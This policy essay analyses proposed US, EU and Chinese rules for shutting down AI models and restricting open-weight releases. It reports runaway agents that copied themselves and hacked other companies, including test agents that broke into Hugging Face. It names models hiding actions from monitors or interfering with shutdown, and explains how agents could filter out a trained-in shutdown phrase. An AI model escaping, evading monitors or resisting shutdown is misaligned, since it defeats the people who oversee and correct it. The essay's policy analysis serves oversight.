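The bill applies only to companies that run an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, offer that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

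The company must be able to stop the model's inference, cut off all users or a single account, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, because a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

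The secretary of homeland security would give the order through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include a model hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with a shutdown or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster.

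After an order, the company must preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it has complied, which DHS then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails automatically if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress gets a report on every order. This procedure is much better than the one behind the Fable order, although the bill would not stop officials from using export controls again.

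Fines run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations, such as having no off switch, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the higher fine may be too low to deter the biggest companies. In the earlier example, withdrawing a popular model cost its developer $50 million a day, so a company that cared only about money would keep the model running and pay the fine. The attorney general could still ask a court to make the company obey.

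The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," a gap its drafters may not have noticed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. The government could argue that this no longer counted as testing once the agents were on another company's servers, and it would probably have the better case. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

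### Copies on other people's machines

The bill does not address downloaded copies. It mentions weights mainly in a list of factors that DHS must consider when it updates the definitions each year, including how a developer makes the weights available. A company that published a model without selling access to it would probably have no duties under the bill.

Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so the bill might apply to it if the company earned enough. Even then, it is unclear what the duty to "shut down such technology" would require. Shutting down only Moonshot's own servers would leave strangers' copies running. If the duty covers every copy, no company could comply after publishing its weights, so the duty would amount to a ban on publishing them, which Congress never debated.

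Lieu seems to have had closed models in mind. In an August interview that his office reposted (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorization. The bill would be useful for those models because it would turn a voluntary off switch into a legal duty, but it wouldn't help a company notice a runaway agent any sooner. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would start only when the company became aware of it, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to become aware of the Medicare intrusion.

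In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies they didn't run. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it so that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The change let open-weight developers comply, but it also meant that the duty didn't apply to a runaway copy of an open-weight model.

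SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model and put safeguards in place before release, and prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection looks stronger now that some small open-weight models can copy themselves.

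A law could instead require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned such a bill. This is practical for a hosted service. In an open-weight model, the mechanism would have to be either in the program that runs the weights, where the user can delete it, or in the weights themselves. For example, a developer could train a model to stop working whenever it read a secret phrase. But an owner could remove this behavior by fine-tuning, and once defenders had used the phrase in public, every other agent could filter it out. The phrase might still work once, which could be useful in an emergency.

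### Testing before the weights are public

The European Union's AI Act focuses mostly on the period before release. It excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

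The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but anyone who has already downloaded it can ignore the recall. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue give a developer a good reason to be careful before publishing a model, but the developer cannot undo publication.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses publication more explicitly. Its July 22 version defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying, and gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that had sold access to a model would therefore need to assess its risks again before letting people download it. This is a sensible rule, because a model that was safe enough to sell access to may not be safe enough once the company can no longer shut it down.

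But the July version would not have made the company wait. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that developers would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks "before or when" they deploy it, so the report and the weights could go online at the same time. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous outside verification. Google, which publishes the Gemma models, is well above those thresholds, but a specialist such as Moonshot or Z.ai may not be.

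The government's strongest tool in the July version was an emergency order, which let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there. Defying the order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, criminal charges.

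Expiry dates on orders protect a company from an indefinite ban without evidence, but for open weights the timing of the order matters more. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights. If an American company did the same, an order during those twelve days could keep the weights private, while a later order could only stop the company from handing out more copies.

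Officials might also struggle to show that the risk was imminent and catastrophic. The July text requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Agents that stole a few thousand dollars from each of a million people could do more than $1 billion in damage without causing any single incident of that size.

### Models that fall below the line

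These laws mostly decide which models to cover by how much computing went into them. A common estimate for language models is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to train and run. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had a trillion parameters but used 32 billion at a time, and it learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

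6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger and may well exceed the EU's threshold. But a threshold of 10²⁶ will probably exclude models like Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries.

The Commission can add a model to its list even if its training used less computing than the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, let the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it. A threshold that can only rise makes sense for sparing small companies as computing gets cheaper, but not for addressing a danger that is moving into smaller models.

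### Where the federal bills stood in December

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden several.

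| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | Checks on a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards before internal or outside use |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff's bill, announced December 3 | Independent organizations verify models, and release requires approval |
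| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill, without its original Republican co-lead | Independent organizations verify developers, with no binding federal safety standards |

Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's targets as the most advanced and most dangerous AI. If "release" in his bill includes publishing weights, a license would be the most useful of these tools for open models, because the developer would have to wait for a decision before publishing them. A regulator could approve a model for sale as a service but refuse permission to publish its weights.

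The SAFE AI Act might discourage publication even without a refusal, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A closed developer can limit that liability by cutting off a misbehaving agent, but a company that has published its weights could face claims for as long as anyone runs them. Few American companies would publish a capable model if they still had to pay after a stranger had removed the safeguards, but exempting them in such cases would leave many of the agents that people worry about most outside the rule.

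The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlines a bill with "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that this power would begin almost at once but that most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the testing rules would start in about July 2028. With open-weight models four months behind closed ones, anyone could by then download a model as good as the best closed model of March 2028.

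The politics have improved for the sponsors. In September, Stanciuc wrote that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move, and quoted the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Waiting is especially harmful with open weights, since the moment would come after the release. In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a Republican president could veto them. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

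The Trump administration already vets some models without a new law. In August, three people familiar with the vetting plan told Politico that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the vetting a de facto licensing system and complained that the administration had not published the framework, so that even its coverage was unclear.

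That exemption is backward if the concern is irreversibility, because it requires checks on models that a developer can withdraw but not on models that nobody can. The White House had understandable reasons for it. Open-weight models were weaker at the time, and the administration didn't want to hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones. The first reason became much less convincing when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October.

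### Duties on the companies that run models

Once the weights are public, a law can still regulate the companies that run them for others. The AI Kill Switch Act would do this to a small extent, perhaps by accident. It would cover a company that runs a system, sells access to it and earns enough from it, even if another company developed the system. An American cloud company that made $500 million a year from hosting Kimi would need an off switch for its copy.

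Few hosts are likely to earn that much from a single open-weight model. Congress could set a much lower threshold for hosts, because they would only need to be able to close an account and stop a server, which they can already do. The rule would then cover every agent that buys access to a hosted model.

SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out computers. They would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model, which meant more than 10²⁶ calculations, and be able to shut down whatever that customer was running. Forty H100s, enough to run Kimi, would need about 80 years at full speed to do that many calculations. The rule was meant for secret training projects and would have missed nearly every runaway agent.

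A better rule for agents would be based on how long a server runs unattended, whether anyone answers when the cloud company calls, and what the server is doing to other machines. Cloud companies could apply it to any model, including one trained below every threshold, but it would still miss agents on hijacked machines and at foreign hosts. The EU's rules for people who modify models also leave a gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using about a third as much computing as the original training, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

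### A ban that stops at the border

A complete US ban on publishing capable weights would not bind Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, which make most of the strongest open-weight models. For runaway agents, the date that matters is when the first model with a given ability becomes available anywhere. In this example, which uses invented dates, Chinese developers are ready to publish first, American developers three months later and European developers three months after that.

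| Who stops publishing | When the ability first becomes public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | Month 0, from China | None |
| Only China | Month 3, from the United States | 3 months |
| The United States and China | Month 6, from Europe | 6 months |
| All three | When the agreement breaks down or someone else catches up | Unknown |

An American ban alone achieves nothing here, because Chinese companies publish first. It would achieve more for the kinds of model in which American companies lead. Google's Gemma models, for example, are among the best that run on cheap hardware, though Alibaba's Qwen models are close behind.

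The US could also try to keep foreign models out. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The idea came up again in the summer of 2026, when the administration considered restricting open-weight models.

An import ban would reduce the number of careless operators in one country. In the earlier example, a thousand operators had a 63% chance of losing at least one agent in a year. If a third were American and all of those obeyed the ban, the chance would fall to 49%. But an agent lost in Brazil can attack a hospital in Ohio, and the hospital would no longer be allowed to defend itself with Kimi. Congress could make Hugging Face take down the files, but Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, outside American control.

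The best leverage over Moonshot is probably its interest in paying customers abroad. The EU's law applies to any company that offers a model there, and a government could bar a developer that skipped safety tests from selling its hosted service. Moonshot would then have to decide whether those customers were worth the delay of testing. A developer that only gives its models away has less to lose. It can also exclude a region in its license, as Meta did in 2025 when it withheld rights to Llama 4 from people and companies based in the EU, but the model files still work there.

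### What China would need to agree to

Violations of a ban on releases would be easier to detect than violations of most arms control agreements. Governments can hide a missile or a training run, but not a model that millions of people can download, so neither side would need inspectors to notice a violation. However, they would notice it only after the model was released, which is too late. A government could also let a company "leak" a model and deny involvement. An agreement would therefore need rules on guarding weights as well as publishing them, and someone would have to check that the weights were guarded, which is much more intrusive than watching for releases.

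The two sides would also have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish. Computing thresholds are easy to write down but miss small models. Tests of replication and hacking ability would be better, provided Chinese and American laboratories ran the same tests and trusted each other's results. And the agreement would have to cover what people build from models that are already public.

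China has more to lose from such a deal than the United States. Its companies have won users around the world by giving away models, while the leading American companies sell access to closed ones, so a ban would remove the American companies' main competition. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as better chips or dependable access to American models. But Congress is moving the other way on chips with its proposed ban on Blackwell sales, and the Fable order showed that access to an American model isn't dependable.

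A deal with China still has some chance. Runaway agents would attack Chinese hospitals and banks too, and the Chinese government, which works hard to control what its citizens read online, has its own reasons to dislike software that nobody can control. Chinese authorities also cooperated against the Conficker worm. Beijing could restrict its companies' releases without a treaty, which in the example would do more than an American ban.

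### What a few months would buy

If a permanent ban on releasing open-weight models isn't feasible, governments could delay releases instead. A rule might allow developers to publish a model's weights only after closed models of the same ability had been on sale for a year. Open models already lag closed ones by an average of four months, so the rule would add about eight months. It would add five or six months for hacking skill, where the lag is longer.

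Defenders could use the time to fix flaws that the closed models help them find. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the update against the Conficker worm after some three months. If updates had continued at that pace, reaching 70% of the remaining machines every three months, about 20% would have been vulnerable after four months and under 1% after twelve.

In reality, the last machines take much longer to update, since some owners never update anything. A delay would help well-run organizations a lot but do very little for neglected machines, which are all an agent needs. It would also be far too short for slower defenses, such as putting license checks in new chips.

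A standing delay would help more than a single pause, however. If weights were always published a year late, runaway agents would generally face defenders whose models were a year better than their own. But small companies and poorer countries would also always be a year behind, or would have to rent a model that Washington can switch off. The rule also has to cover whoever publishes first, so, like a ban, it would fail if that publisher were outside US jurisdiction.

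### Would these laws protect the big closed developers?

Decentralists suspect that release laws are meant to stop others from giving away capable models, so that everyone has to buy from the few companies that sell them. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it only after people noticed that they hadn't, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology site Techdirt. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but the headline of Masnick's article accuses it of wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Anthropic has never published the weights of a model, so it would lose nothing under rules on publishing them.

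Supporters of the bills reply that the bills were written to spare small companies. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the Republican who originally co-led the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement that tying the rules to large AI spending "allows smaller innovators to spend their time building new technologies". The July thresholds support this. Only companies with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years needed an annual outside audit, so even a $10 million audit would come to at most about 3% of such a company's average yearly AI spending. The burden of the AI Kill Switch Act falls almost entirely on big hosted services, and if anything the act favors companies that publish their weights.

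A spending threshold answers the complaint on behalf of small developers, but most small companies download models rather than develop them. A law that applied only to Google, Meta and Alibaba could still leave a startup with nothing free to build on if those companies stopped publishing their models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

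There is also some evidence against the theory that closed developers want strict laws to shut out rivals. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. A company trying to shut out rivals would have asked for a stricter law. The draft does fit Howard's broader worry about capture, that regulated companies end up helping to write the rules.

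How much a law entrenches closed developers depends mostly on which duty it imposes. Requiring companies to be able to shut down models on their own servers hardly affects open-weight models. Requiring a test before publication makes open-weight models somewhat more expensive, but it need not favor closed models if they face the same test. Liability without a time limit, or a ban, would leave the market to companies that keep their weights private, but these measures are also the most likely to keep a dangerous model from spreading. A regulator could reduce this conflict between safety and competition by publishing the test in advance and letting any developer who passes release the weights without a committee's permission.
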